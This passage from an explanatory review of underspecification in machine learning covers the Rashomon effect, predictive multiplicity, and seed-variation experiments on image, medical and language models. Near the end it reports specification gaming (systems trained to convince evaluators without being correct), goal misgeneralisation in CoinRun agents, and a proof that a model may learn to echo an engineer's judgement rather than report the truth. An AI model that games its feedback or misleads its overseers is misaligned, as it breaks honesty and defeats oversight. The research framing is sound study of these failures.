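dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) I

Infections therefore grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts determine this rate but not β or D separately, because they again provide one equation for two unknowns.

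The following values are an illustrative calculation on this model and do not come from the paper.

| | Short infectious period | Long infectious period |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission rate β | 0.4 a day | 0.25 a day |
| Infectious period D | 5 days | 20 days |
| Early growth, β − 1/D | 0.2 a day | 0.2 a day |
| R₀ = βD | 2 | 5 |
| Share of population infectious at the peak | 15% | 48% |
| Early growth if β halves | 0 | 0.075 a day |

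In both cases, ten infections become about 550 in 20 days. R₀ is the number of people whom one infectious person infects in a fully susceptible population, and it determines the peak. Infections stop rising when each infectious person infects one other on average, which happens when the susceptible share has dropped to 1/R₀. By then a share of (ln R₀)/R₀ has recovered. Everyone else is infectious:

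peak share = 1 − (1 + ln R₀)/R₀

*A retrospective assessment of forecasting the peak* (Keeling and Dyson, 2024) derives a more general version that allows for some people being immune at the start.

A hospital planner or a government considering restrictions would need to know which column is right. Halving β stops the first epidemic from growing, but the second keeps doubling about every nine days. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to early infections, the forecast depended on the fitting procedure's starting value for D, much as the fall detector depends on its starting weights.

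Outside information can determine which column is correct. If studies showed that patients were infectious for about five days, β would have to be 0.4, leaving only the first column. Keeling and Dyson note that household transmission data can help in this way but take longer to collect.

England faced a more complicated version of this problem in December 2021. According to Keeling and Dyson, early data showed that the Omicron variant of the coronavirus was growing much faster than its predecessor, Delta, but did not give reliable estimates of its severity or the time between one infection and the next. One model's preliminary results put the peak anywhere from 1,500 to 25,000 hospital admissions a day. Part of that range came from different assumptions about restrictions rather than uncertainty about the virus.

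### When more data of the same kind won't help

More testing helps little if it happens too early. Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne (2023), in *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time*, simulated an epidemic and calculated how much a researcher could expect to learn about its parameters. Before the peak, increasing the number of observations from 10 to 40 made little difference. Observations spread over a longer period were much more informative, because infections after the peak decline at a rate that depends mainly on D.

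A held-out test whose data always come from the same source can't distinguish between two explanations that fit everything that source could produce. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, prove a limit on what any learning method can achieve in that situation. Suppose the two explanations disagree about a share d of possible interventions, which are deliberate changes to the system. Any prediction in a disputed case is wrong under at least one of the explanations, so the learner's error rates under the two add up to at least d. At least one of those error rates is therefore d/2 or more, however much data is collected from the same source.

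The same researchers trained neural networks on 60,000 images of three handwritten digits, in which the colour of the ink went together with the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on held-out images. When the researchers edited one digit at a time, the networks' answers differed from labels based on shape in 26% of cases, as did labels based on colour. Nothing in the original images favoured shape over colour, although a person asked to read digits would have assumed they should go by shape.

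### Equal test error, unequal damage

The simple detector and the epidemic model have only two unknowns each. Neural networks often have more weights than training examples, and D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simplified network mathematically to see what underspecification does in that setting. It is called a random-feature model and has the form

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x) + … + a_Nσ(w_N·x)

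Each wⱼ is a fixed list of random weights, and σ is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts only the numbers a₁ to a_N. Redrawing the fixed weights gives a new model, but when the model and the dataset are large, nearly every draw leads to the same test error.

The researchers then picked one of these models and used its random weights to design a small shift in the inputs. The shift greatly increased that model's error but barely affected models with other random weights. This is partly because two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.1, so moving an input along one moves it only a tenth as far along the other. A shift in a direction to which one model is especially sensitive will therefore usually affect another model much less.

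The analysis shows that equal held-out scores cannot rule out the possibility that a carpet or a new sensor would damage a particular model's performance. It does not show that either would, because the researchers designed their shift to cause that damage. It also doesn't identify a safer model, since they could have designed a different shift against any of the others. D'Amour and colleagues went on to test whether such differences appear under realistic changes, using image classifiers, language models and medical systems.

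### Rashomon and its descendants

Statisticians had known for decades that different models can fit the same data equally well. Breiman (2001) gave this its best-known name, the Rashomon effect, in *Statistical Modeling*. In the film *Rashomon*, four witnesses to a crime agree on the facts but tell very different stories about what happened.

In Breiman's main example, a statistician has 30 variables and wants to predict an outcome from the best five. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five, and many of the resulting equations may have errors within 1% of the lowest. Breiman shows three such equations. Two of them share only one variable, and the third shares none with either. A statistician who published only one equation would mislead readers about which variables matter.

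Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data with different random starting weights. The runs ended in 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. D'Amour (2021) admits in *Revisiting Rashomon* to noticing only after finishing the 2020 study that Breiman had already done a small version of its experiment.

*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) introduced the term "Rashomon set" for the models that fit about equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defines it as the models whose training loss is below a threshold. F* is nearly the same, but it depends on expected loss on new data. According to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), researchers can now list or represent whole Rashomon sets for simple types of model, such as decision trees, instead of only sampling a few members.

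*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) reports that when a Rashomon set is large, models that are both simple and accurate tend to exist. A large set may therefore be good for a team that wants a model people can understand, because the team may not have to give up much accuracy to get one.

Breiman suggested averaging many of the competing models, which makes predictions more stable and often more accurate. D'Amour objects that averaging contradictory causal models rarely gives the right answer. In the epidemic example, the average of the two peaks is about 32% of the population, which is far too high if D is 5 days and far too low if D is 20.

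### Conflicting predictions about individuals

Breiman was mostly concerned with explanations, while Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, looked at how equally good models affect the people they make predictions about. They call conflicting predictions from such models predictive multiplicity, and they measure it in two ways. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if developers replaced their model with a single equally good model. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one equally good model.

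In their artificial example, 100 people fall into four groups of 25, and four classifiers each get a different group wrong, so each is 75% accurate. Any two classifiers disagree about 50 people, so discrepancy is 50%. But everyone's prediction depends on which classifier is chosen, so ambiguity is 100%.

They also trained classifiers on data about COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. A classifier only 1% less accurate than the best one disagreed with it about over 17% of people. Across all the competing classifiers, the predictions for 44% of people depended on which classifier was chosen.

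Models that agree on every yes-or-no answer can still estimate different risks. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) shows one model giving a person a risk of 9.3% and a competing model giving the same person 40%. Neither would trigger an alarm set at 50%, but the second would trigger one set at 20%.

Marx and colleagues also prove that accuracy limits how much two models can disagree. When two yes-or-no classifiers disagree about an example, exactly one of them is wrong, so the number of disagreements cannot exceed their combined errors. If the best detector is wrong on 5% of recordings and a competitor on 6%, they can disagree on at most 11%. This limit applies only to the recordings on which the team measured those errors, so the same two detectors could still disagree about every fall on carpet.

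D'Amour and colleagues concentrated on cases like the carpet, where equally good predictors are applied to data from outside the training distribution. They treated the problem as a property of the whole pipeline, since the data, the optimiser and the final test all affect which predictor a team ends up with. Their work was new mostly in the scale of its evidence. D'Amour later described it as a large-scale study of Rashomon effects, so the researchers did not claim to have discovered that many good models can coexist.

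A pipeline's ordinary variation may reveal only a small part of F*. *Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets* (2026) describes ten baseline runs on a dataset of gene measurements, and then a deliberate search for models that performed well but relied on different genes. The search found three models that shared no important genes with the ten runs. So a team that retrains its detector ten times and sees no difference cannot conclude that its data allow only one solution.

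### An incomplete specification is a different problem

A written statement or a training pipeline can be underspecified, and either can have the problem without the other. The specification for the A320's lock, for example, left out some landings, but the lock had no training pipeline.

Conversely, suppose the specification for the watch requires the detector to catch 95% of falls on carpet, but the developers still train and test it only on recordings from the senior homes. F* is then as large as before, and whether the detector meets the requirement still depends on chance.

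A third team might forget about carpet and use a pipeline whose models all miss falls on it. The specification is incomplete, but the pipeline isn't underspecified in this respect, because retraining always leads to the same failure. D'Amour and Heller blur this distinction when they describe underspecification as the gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and those the pipeline enforces. That description would cover the third team's pipeline, although the 2022 definition requires predictors that differ. The narrower definition is more useful for diagnosis. If equally good models behave differently, the pipeline doesn't determine that behaviour, whereas a failure they all share needs another explanation.

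The two problems also need different work. Interviewing wearers can reveal that they have carpets, but F* stays the same until the developers use that information in the pipeline. They may not need to change the training data. Validation is part of the pipeline, so they could add the fall on carpet to the final test and reject any detector that misses it. Of the simple detectors with w₁ + w₂ = 1, only those with w₂ above 1/3 would pass.

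An underspecified pipeline can help a team find a gap in its specification. If two fall detectors with the same held-out score disagree about a slow slide from a chair to the floor, the developers have to ask which is right, and they may discover that nobody has decided whether the slide counts as a fall.

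## What have experiments shown about underspecified pipelines?

A team has to train more than one detector to find out whether its pipeline leaves slow slides, or anything else, to chance. D'Amour and colleagues made this a standard procedure in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Newer models have since replaced nearly all the ones they tested, so their results are evidence of what can happen, not of how much current models vary.

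### The retraining protocol

The researchers run one pipeline several times, changing only choices that shouldn't matter, usually the random seed. They check that the resulting models have nearly equal held-out scores, which places them all in the near-optimal set F*. Then they give every model the same stress tests.

| Stress test | How it works | Example for the watch |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified | Divide the test data into groups and score each group separately. | Recall for wearers with a tremor |
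| Shifted | Use test data that differ from the training data in a known way. | Falls on carpet |
| Contrastive | Change one thing about an input and compare the outputs. | The same recording with the watch turned round |

D'Amour and colleagues look at the spread between models as well as their average performance, because a failure that all the models share is not evidence of underspecification. Ten fall detectors might catch an average of 60% of falls on carpet either because each catches about 60% or because they range from 40% to 80%. The safety of a wearer with carpets depends on the random seed only in the second case.

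Researchers compare the spread in the models' scores on carpet with the spread on the held-out test, and check whether held-out scores predict the scores on carpet. If they do, the models were not equally good to begin with. Researchers also check that the models differ systematically, because scattered mistakes can produce some spread by chance.

Changing the random seed reaches only part of F*, so D'Amour and colleagues expect that changing the optimiser, batch size or weight initialisation method would reveal much more of it.

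### Photographs

For their first deep learning case, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the held-out test, with a standard deviation of only 0.11 percentage points. The researchers then fine-tuned (trained further) 30 copies of BiT on ImageNet. BiT is a larger model that its developers had pretrained on a much bigger set of other images. These copies averaged 86.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.09 points.

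Most of the stress tests applied a strong artificial corruption to ImageNet's test photographs. Another used ObjectNet, which has photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The figures below are average accuracies, with standard deviations in percentage points.

| Test | ResNet-50 | Standard deviation | BiT | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held-out | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
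| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

ResNet-50 models varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on the held-out test. The standard deviation on pixelated images was 2.4 points, so the best and worst of 50 models would typically differ by about 11 points. The models barely differed on brighter images, so the same pipeline can determine one behaviour fairly well while leaving another almost undetermined.

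Held-out scores did not reliably predict how well a model would handle a given corruption, and neither did its performance on a different corruption. A team that picked the best seed for pixelated images would have had no reason to expect good results on altered contrast. ObjectNet was a partial exception. Among the BiT models, held-out accuracy and ObjectNet accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.47, where 0 means the two orderings are unrelated and 1 means they are identical.

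Averaging the models' predictions improved held-out accuracy, as expected, but on pixelated images even an average of all 50 models was never more accurate than the best single model.

### How much of the spread is chance?

Two equally good models will usually get slightly different scores on a finite test, simply because they make mistakes on different examples. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, worked out how to separate this noise from real differences. Let εᵢ be the share of training runs that get test example i wrong. If a run's mistakes on different examples are independent, like separate coin flips, the variance of the error rate on n examples is

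(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

Any variance beyond this is due to real differences between the runs:

real variance ≈ observed variance − (1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

(The exact formula multiplies the right-hand side by n/(n − 1), which makes no practical difference for a test with thousands of examples.)

Jordan trained a small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories. Accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and independent mistakes alone would have produced 0.145. The real standard deviation is therefore about

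√(0.149² − 0.145²) ≈ 0.03 points

Seeds that did well on one set of images also had little advantage on another. When Jordan split the test set in two, the runs that scored in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) replicated the main result with 10,000 runs for each of several settings. In every setting, the real variance was at most a fifth of the observed variance.

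Jordan then trained 1,000 copies of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on ImageNet. The real standard deviation was again tiny on the held-out test, at 0.034 points, but it was 0.179 points on ObjectNet and 0.257 on a set of sketches. This supports both parts of the underspecification argument, because the models were almost equally good on the training distribution but really did differ on shifted data. The ObjectNet estimate is close to the 0.2 points that D'Amour and colleagues found for ResNet-50.

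However, the effect is small in most of these tests. Even on sketches, the best and worst of 50 networks would differ by little more than one percentage point. The 2.4-point figure for pixelated images is an extreme case.

Jordan also found that almost any disturbance early in training has the same effect as a new seed. One experiment trained pairs of networks with the same seed but multiplied a single weight in one of them by 1.001 near the start. After long training, the two networks gave different predictions for 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with different seeds. A team can therefore reproduce its model by fixing the seed, but its choice of that model is still arbitrary.

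### Medical models

Small test sets make chance differences larger, which matters for the medical cases. D'Amour and colleagues studied one model that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. They fine-tuned it ten times, changing only the random starting point, and tested each version on images from a camera type missing from the training data. The score was the probability that a model ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one. Scores varied more on the new camera's images than on the standard test. If the true spreads were equal, a difference at least this large would arise only about 0.7% of the time (p = 0.007).

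But the new camera contributed only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard test. If the models' mistakes are independent, a test 13 times smaller gives a spread about √13 ≈ 3.6 times larger, even when the models are equally good. The researchers allowed for the uncertainty in each measured spread, but that doesn't necessarily remove this inflation. Their comparison of two individual models is more convincing. The two models' predicted probabilities were about equally accurate on each of the four familiar camera types, but clearly differed on the new one. A clinic that referred everyone above a fixed probability could therefore refer different patients depending on which model it had received.

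The evidence from skin photographs is weaker. The researchers trained ten models to identify skin conditions and compared their accuracy across skin types. To see how much spread sampling noise could explain, they shuffled the skin-type labels many times and measured the spread in each shuffled group. In three of the four skin types, noise easily explained the result (p = 0.54, 0.42 and 0.29). Only type IV, with 798 images, stood out (p = 0.03). Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, point out that nobody corrected these figures for running four tests. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result that extreme would be

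1 − (1 − 0.03)⁴ ≈ 11%

so this case is a reason to collect more data and not much more. D'Amour and colleagues themselves called the analysis exploratory.

Another system predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. Its data came from the health records of 703,782 US patients. The injury is about equally common at all hours, but hospitals take most routine blood samples between midnight and noon. Later samples more often come from patients under close watch. Among patients tested for creatinine, which doctors measure to diagnose the injury, the rate was 5% to 6% in the first half of the day and about 9% in the second. A model can therefore use the time of a test as a sign of illness, which would be unreliable in a hospital with a different routine.

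D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 models, using five seeds for each of three types of network. They shifted the times in the test records and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell and the gap between the best and worst models grew, though only modestly. Within each quarter of the day, the gap was 1.1 to 1.2 points on the original records and 1.6 to 2.0 points on the altered ones. For the five networks of the best-performing type, which differed only in their seeds, it grew from 0.2 or 0.3 points to 0.4 or 0.5. (The paper also gives an overall range of 34.59 to 36.61 for the original records, but the lower figure doesn't fit its own breakdown by time of day.)

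Decisions about individual patients varied much more than these averages. When the researchers moved early-morning records to the evening and removed the extra tests, one model withdrew 1,700 of its warnings and another, with a different seed, withdrew 1,663. Only 646 of the withdrawn warnings were the same. Some of the difference probably comes from patients so close to the threshold that a slight change in estimated risk moves them across it, but the seed can still determine whether they get a warning.

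The clock wasn't necessary for a good score, since a model trained without it scored 36.8, slightly above all the others. However, the time of day could still be predicted from that model with 85% accuracy, because other features carried the same information. Removing the clock therefore didn't guarantee that the model made no use of the time.

The genetic case shows that the problem isn't limited to neural networks or random seeds. D'Amour and colleagues built simple linear models that predict pressure inside the eye from a person's genes, age, sex and body mass index. People tend to inherit neighbouring genetic variants together, so many variants are almost interchangeable as predictors. The researchers grouped 4,054 relevant variants into 129 clusters and made 1,000 models, each using a different set of variants with one from each cluster.

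These models were fitted to data on 82,309 British people. They performed about equally well on another 9,662 British people, but their performance varied far more on 14,898 non-British people. A model's performance on the British test group hardly predicted its performance on the non-British group (rank correlation 0.135). Sample size can't explain the wider spread, since the non-British group was larger than the British test group. Representatives chosen by a standard tool did slightly better than random choices on the British test group, but not on the non-British group.

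### Language models and stereotypes

D'Amour and colleagues also tested BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They pretrained its large version, which has 340 million parameters (adjustable weights), from scratch five times. They then fine-tuned each of the five models 20 times for each task, which gave them 100 models per task.

One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. The models' ratings consistently correlated with human ratings, with coefficients of 0.87 to 0.90. For a contrastive stress test, the researchers had each model rate the similarity of "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking". The difference between the two ratings shows which gender a model associates with doctors. The researchers repeated this for many occupations and correlated the differences with the share of women in each occupation in the United States.

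Across the 100 models, this correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Models that relied heavily on gender were at most slightly better at the original task, so a team could have had a less stereotyped model with little or no loss in held-out performance. On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, all the models were 96.0% to 96.5% accurate, but the gender correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. That range is about as wide as the one earlier research had found between entirely different types of model, 0.31 to 0.55.

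The pretraining seed mattered as well as the fine-tuning seed. Models from the same pretraining run had similar gender correlations, especially in the pronoun task. Developers who download a pretrained model therefore start with tendencies that another run of the same pretraining might not have produced, and they won't discover this by retraining only their own part of the pipeline. The five pretrained models also differed by 3.35 points on a test of social stereotypes, more than the gap between the top six models on the test's public ranking, even though those six differed in size, design and training data.

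The researchers trained 20 copies of an older kind of language model, which represents each word by a fixed list of numbers. All 20 had strong stereotyped associations with gender. But whether some of the associations with race were statistically significant depended on the seed, so only those are evidence of underspecification.

Held-out accuracy also predicted performance on some stress tests better than on others. When the researchers fine-tuned BERT to decide whether one sentence follows from another, held-out accuracy stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%. Its rank correlation with stress-test accuracy was about 0.4 for misspelled sentences, but only 0.07 for a test designed to catch models that rely on the two sentences sharing words.

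### Strong correlations between models, weak ones between seeds

Miller and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They trained more than 3,000 models of many types and found that held-out accuracy often predicts accuracy on shifted data almost perfectly. Across 219 ImageNet models, it explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on ImageNet-V2, a new test set built in the same way as the original (R² = 0.996, after they rescaled both accuracies). But across Jordan's 1,000 networks, which differed only in their seeds, it explained less than 1% of the variation on the same two tests.

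Both results can be right, because R² depends on how much the models' held-out accuracies differ. Suppose a model's accuracy on shifted data equals its held-out accuracy, minus a constant, plus a deviation of its own. If s is the standard deviation of held-out accuracy and d that of the deviations, and the two are unrelated, then

R² = s² / (s² + d²)

If the typical deviation d is 0.25 points, roughly what Jordan measured on sketches, then R² depends on the spread s among the models compared. Across models of many types, s might be 10 points, which gives an R² of 0.999. Across seeds, s is 0.034 points, which gives an R² of 0.018, and noise in the held-out scores lowers it further, to about 0.0015. The deviations are the same size in both cases, but they are negligible compared with the difference between a poor type of model and a good one, and large compared with the difference between two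 seeds.

Where the strong correlation holds, a team can improve accuracy on shifted data by moving to a type of model with better held-out accuracy, but not by training the same type 50 times and keeping the copy with the best held-out score. Miller and colleagues likewise see no clear contradiction between their findings and those on underspecification. They also mostly measured accuracy, so their results do not show that held-out scores predict a particular behaviour such as relying on stereotypes.

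Miller and colleagues also found exceptions, such as Camelyon17, a dataset for detecting tumours in images of tissue. Its shifted test uses images from a hospital that contributed no training data. Models with 95% held-out accuracy scored from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging ten runs of each type of model, which should cancel most of the variation due to seeds, hardly changed R² (0.39 instead of 0.40). Most of the variation must therefore have come from other choices that the held-out test couldn't distinguish, such as the type of network. A team that checked its pipeline only by changing seeds could have missed much of it.

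### Have scale and pretraining narrowed the spread?

The evidence is mixed on whether larger, pretrained models vary less. Two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 16% of held-out ImageNet photographs and 51% of those in ObjectNet. For the larger, pretrained BiT, the figures were 6% and 25%. The spread in accuracy across copies was also smaller for BiT on pixelated images, at 0.8 points compared with 2.4 for ResNet-50, but it was more than twice as large on ObjectNet and on images with altered contrast. Part of that increase is probably because ResNet-50 got only 9% of the altered-contrast images right, which left its copies little room to differ. The 30 BiT models also shared a single pretraining run, so comparing them could not show the kind of variation that pretraining caused in BERT.

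Pretraining on ImageNet did not help with Camelyon17 either, as held-out accuracy then predicted accuracy at the new hospital even less well, with an R² of 0.05. Training on images with artificially varied colours, which imitated differences in how hospitals stain tissue, raised the R² to 0.77. General pretraining may therefore help less than a small change based on knowledge of the problem.

A larger model's results on the held-out test can even vary more between training runs than a smaller model's. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise sentences with the same meaning. The real standard deviation was 0.21 points for the smaller version and 2.08 for the larger. Jordan treats this as a case of unstable training, for which earlier researchers had suggested remedies such as training for longer in smaller steps. It therefore needn't happen with every large model.

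Theory doesn't settle whether more accurate models disagree less between runs. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) describes two opposing arguments. One is that two runs of a pipeline should disagree about as often as each of them is wrong, so more accurate models should disagree less. The other is that a model that gains accuracy by becoming more complex can also vary more between runs. In the paper's experiments with networks of different sizes, overall performance stayed stable, but the examples affected by disagreement changed.

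The few measurements on newer language models mostly concern fine-tuning. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that researchers rarely compare several seeds because fine-tuning large models is expensive, and that they have hardly studied how randomness in training affects a model's biases. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned with five seeds on two standard collections of language tasks. On the most variable task, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 4.3 points (a variance of 18.2). No seed was consistently best, including 42, which some practitioners believe to be lucky. Five runs give only a rough estimate, and some of the spread may be noise from small test sets.

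*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) at first compared training methods by running each one once. Repeating a single method with only the seed changed produced results that varied about twice as much as the sampling error researchers usually report. Independent mistakes on a fixed test cannot produce more variation than its ordinary sampling error, so by Jordan's reasoning these models probably differed in real ability. Some of the improvements the paper had measured were smaller than the difference between two runs of the same method.

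These experiments don't show how much a current frontier model would change if its developer repeated all of pretraining with a new seed. The BERT experiment did this only five times, for a model with 340 million parameters. Fine-tuning studies can show that variation persists in newer models, but they don't measure the variation that comes from pretraining.

Predictions for individual people can also change while average performance stays stable. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) argues that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to give information about performance for specific individuals. It proposes measuring predictive multiplicity to provide this information, and suggests that this may be especially important when the data in use differ from the training data. For the watch, the makers could train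 ten detectors with different seeds and record how many recognise each wearer's test falls. If only five recognise a wearer's falls, whether the watch detects them depends on which seed the makers choose, even if all ten detectors have a recall of 95%.

Even if the detectors agreed, they could all be wrong. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* points out that comparing models cannot reveal a mistake they all make. If all ten detectors miss a slow slide to the floor, the makers need a correctly labelled recording of such a slide to find the error.

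## How does underspecification differ from other explanations of failure?

If ten retrained detectors all miss a slow slide to the floor, the choice of seed doesn't explain the failure. Researchers have described several ways for a model to score well and then fail in use. To tell them apart, it helps to ask whether any of the best-scoring models would have worked in use, and whether the pipeline could have identified it.

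When a pipeline is underspecified, F* includes detectors that catch a fall on carpet, but the held-out score doesn't distinguish them from the others in F*.

### When the best score goes to a bad model

D'Amour and colleagues, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, contrast underspecification with structural failure, in which a model that works as intended cannot get the best held-out score. They cite a 2019 study by Winkler and colleagues of a neural network that diagnosed skin lesions from photographs and relied strongly on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photographs don't show, so a model would need the ink to get the best possible score. In a clinic, the model would be helping to make that judgement before anyone had drawn the ink.

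Suppose a held-out test set contains 1,000 photographs of lesions, 500 of them cancers, and doctors marked 450 of the cancers and 50 of the harmless lesions with ink. A model that uses only the skin classifies 800 correctly, while a model that uses only the ink classifies 900 correctly. On photographs without ink, the skin model is still right 80% of the time, but the ink model classifies every lesion as harmless and misses all the cancers. Testing on more photographs from the same doctors would only make the ink model's ten-point advantage clearer, whereas more data of the same kind would not help choose between the models an underspecified pipeline can produce.

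The score can also reward the wrong behaviour, which researchers call a misspecified objective or specification gaming. In one experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a car trained to imitate human drivers. Many drivers roll slowly through stop signs, so the car gets a better score if it does too.

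Under an imitation objective, the more dangerous of two cars can also get the better score. Suppose a model gives a 50% probability to hitting a hazard that appears once in 100,000 moments of driving. The logarithmic loss is about 0.69 each time the hazard appears, which adds only 0.000007 to the average. A 0.001 improvement in the model's average loss on ordinary steering would more than offset this.

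Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua treat badly chosen data and a badly chosen loss as the same kind of problem, a gap between what people want and what training measures. This makes sense for diagnosis, because in both cases the good model is outside F* and the pipeline would reject it. The two problems need different repairs, though. Adding photographs without ink would help the skin model, but more data does not correct a badly chosen loss, so recordings of more drivers would not teach the car to stop.

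### Shortcuts

A model has learned a shortcut when it relies on something that accompanies the right answer in the training data but isn't what people meant it to use. According to D'Amour and colleagues, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) points out that many models may do well on held-out data while only some solve the problem as intended.

*Machine Learning with Requirements* describes models built early in the Covid-19 pandemic to detect the disease in chest scans. The developers needed scans of uninfected people for comparison and used a common dataset of children's scans, so the models learned to tell adults from children. A held-out test drawn from the same scans could not have revealed this, because there too the infected people were adults and the uninfected people were children.

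This was a structural failure if some infected people's lungs looked normal on the scans, because an age detector would then have scored higher than a real Covid-19 detector. If every infected person's scan had shown clear signs of the disease, the two could have scored equally well, and nothing in the data would have favoured either. The first case seems more likely, but the account doesn't give enough detail to confirm it. The term "shortcut" therefore describes what a model learned but doesn't explain why the pipeline returned that model.

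### Correct rewards and the wrong goal

In reinforcement learning, a model called an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game that rewarded them only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents generally ignored it and went to the end of the level as skilfully as before.

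The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The reward was correct, since an agent got it only by reaching the coin, but "reach the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same rewards in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this from specification gaming, in which the feedback is wrong. In goal misgeneralisation the feedback is correct but underspecified, because several goals fit it.

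A model's output alone may not show whether it failed because of underspecification or because its training feedback rewarded the wrong behaviour. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model fine-tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, which nevertheless gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery shop. Perhaps fine-tuning had included few harmful questions, so that "give an informative answer" fitted nearly all the feedback. But the developers had also told raters to put helpfulness first, so the feedback may have rewarded harmful advice.

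Goal misgeneralisation is closely related to underspecification. Shah and colleagues start from two settings of a model's weights that both do well in training but behave differently elsewhere. Which one training finds depends on chance and on inductive bias, a learning method's built-in tendency towards some solutions. Langosco and colleagues call their CoinRun task underspecified. Goal misgeneralisation is narrower than underspecification in one respect, because the agent must still act competently in the new setting. An agent that gets stuck when researchers turn its view upside down has not misgeneralised a goal, and neither has a fall detector that misses falls on carpet, since it has no real goal.

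More recent work has made the connection mathematical. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, consider an agent that always pursues the wrong goal. Let α be the share of training levels in which this can cost it any reward, and scale the rewards so that no level is worth more than 1. The agent loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on these, so

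average loss in training ≤ α

If the team ignores differences up to ε, and α ≤ ε, this agent is in the near-optimal set. Suppose that in use a share β of levels separate the two goals, and that pursuing the wrong one can lose the agent more than C in each. The agent can then lose more than βC on average. With α at 1%, β at 90% and C at 0.8, an agent that lost at most 0.01 in training could lose over 0.72 in use. The proof shows only that such an agent can exist, not whether training will find it. Even rare exceptions can be enough to change the result of training. Langosco and colleagues found that randomly placing the coin in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour.

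*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result about honesty. In its example, an AI system learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. If all the labels are right, the rules "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" fit them equally well. The two rules differ only on code with errors too subtle for the engineer to notice. A training method that does not favor one equally capable system over another may produce a system that follows either rule.

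The same researchers show that the outcome changes if, during training, the engineer makes mistakes that the system can learn to predict. Imitating the engineer then gets a strictly better score, so every fully capable system does it. Predictable errors therefore turn a problem that is underspecified with perfect labels into a misspecified one. Both results assume that systems behave optimally under any change to their environment, which real systems do not.

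Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, accept D'Amour and colleagues' account but argue that it may not go far enough. Training might return a bad model even when a good one has a better score. They use a theory of Bayesian inference, which assigns a probability to each possible setting of the weights. Let V be the intended solution and U a simpler, unintended one with a higher loss. Write ℓ for loss, λ for a measure of complexity and n for the number of examples. For large n, their formulas give approximately

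log [ p(U) / p(V) ] ≈ (λ_V − λ_U) log n − n (ℓ_U − ℓ_V)

If the complexities differ by 10 and the losses by 0.01, the simpler solution is more probable until n reaches about 9,100. In that case, a good model exists and could be identified by its score, but training produces a different one. Ordinary training doesn't necessarily find the most probable weights, so this mechanism is possible but not established.

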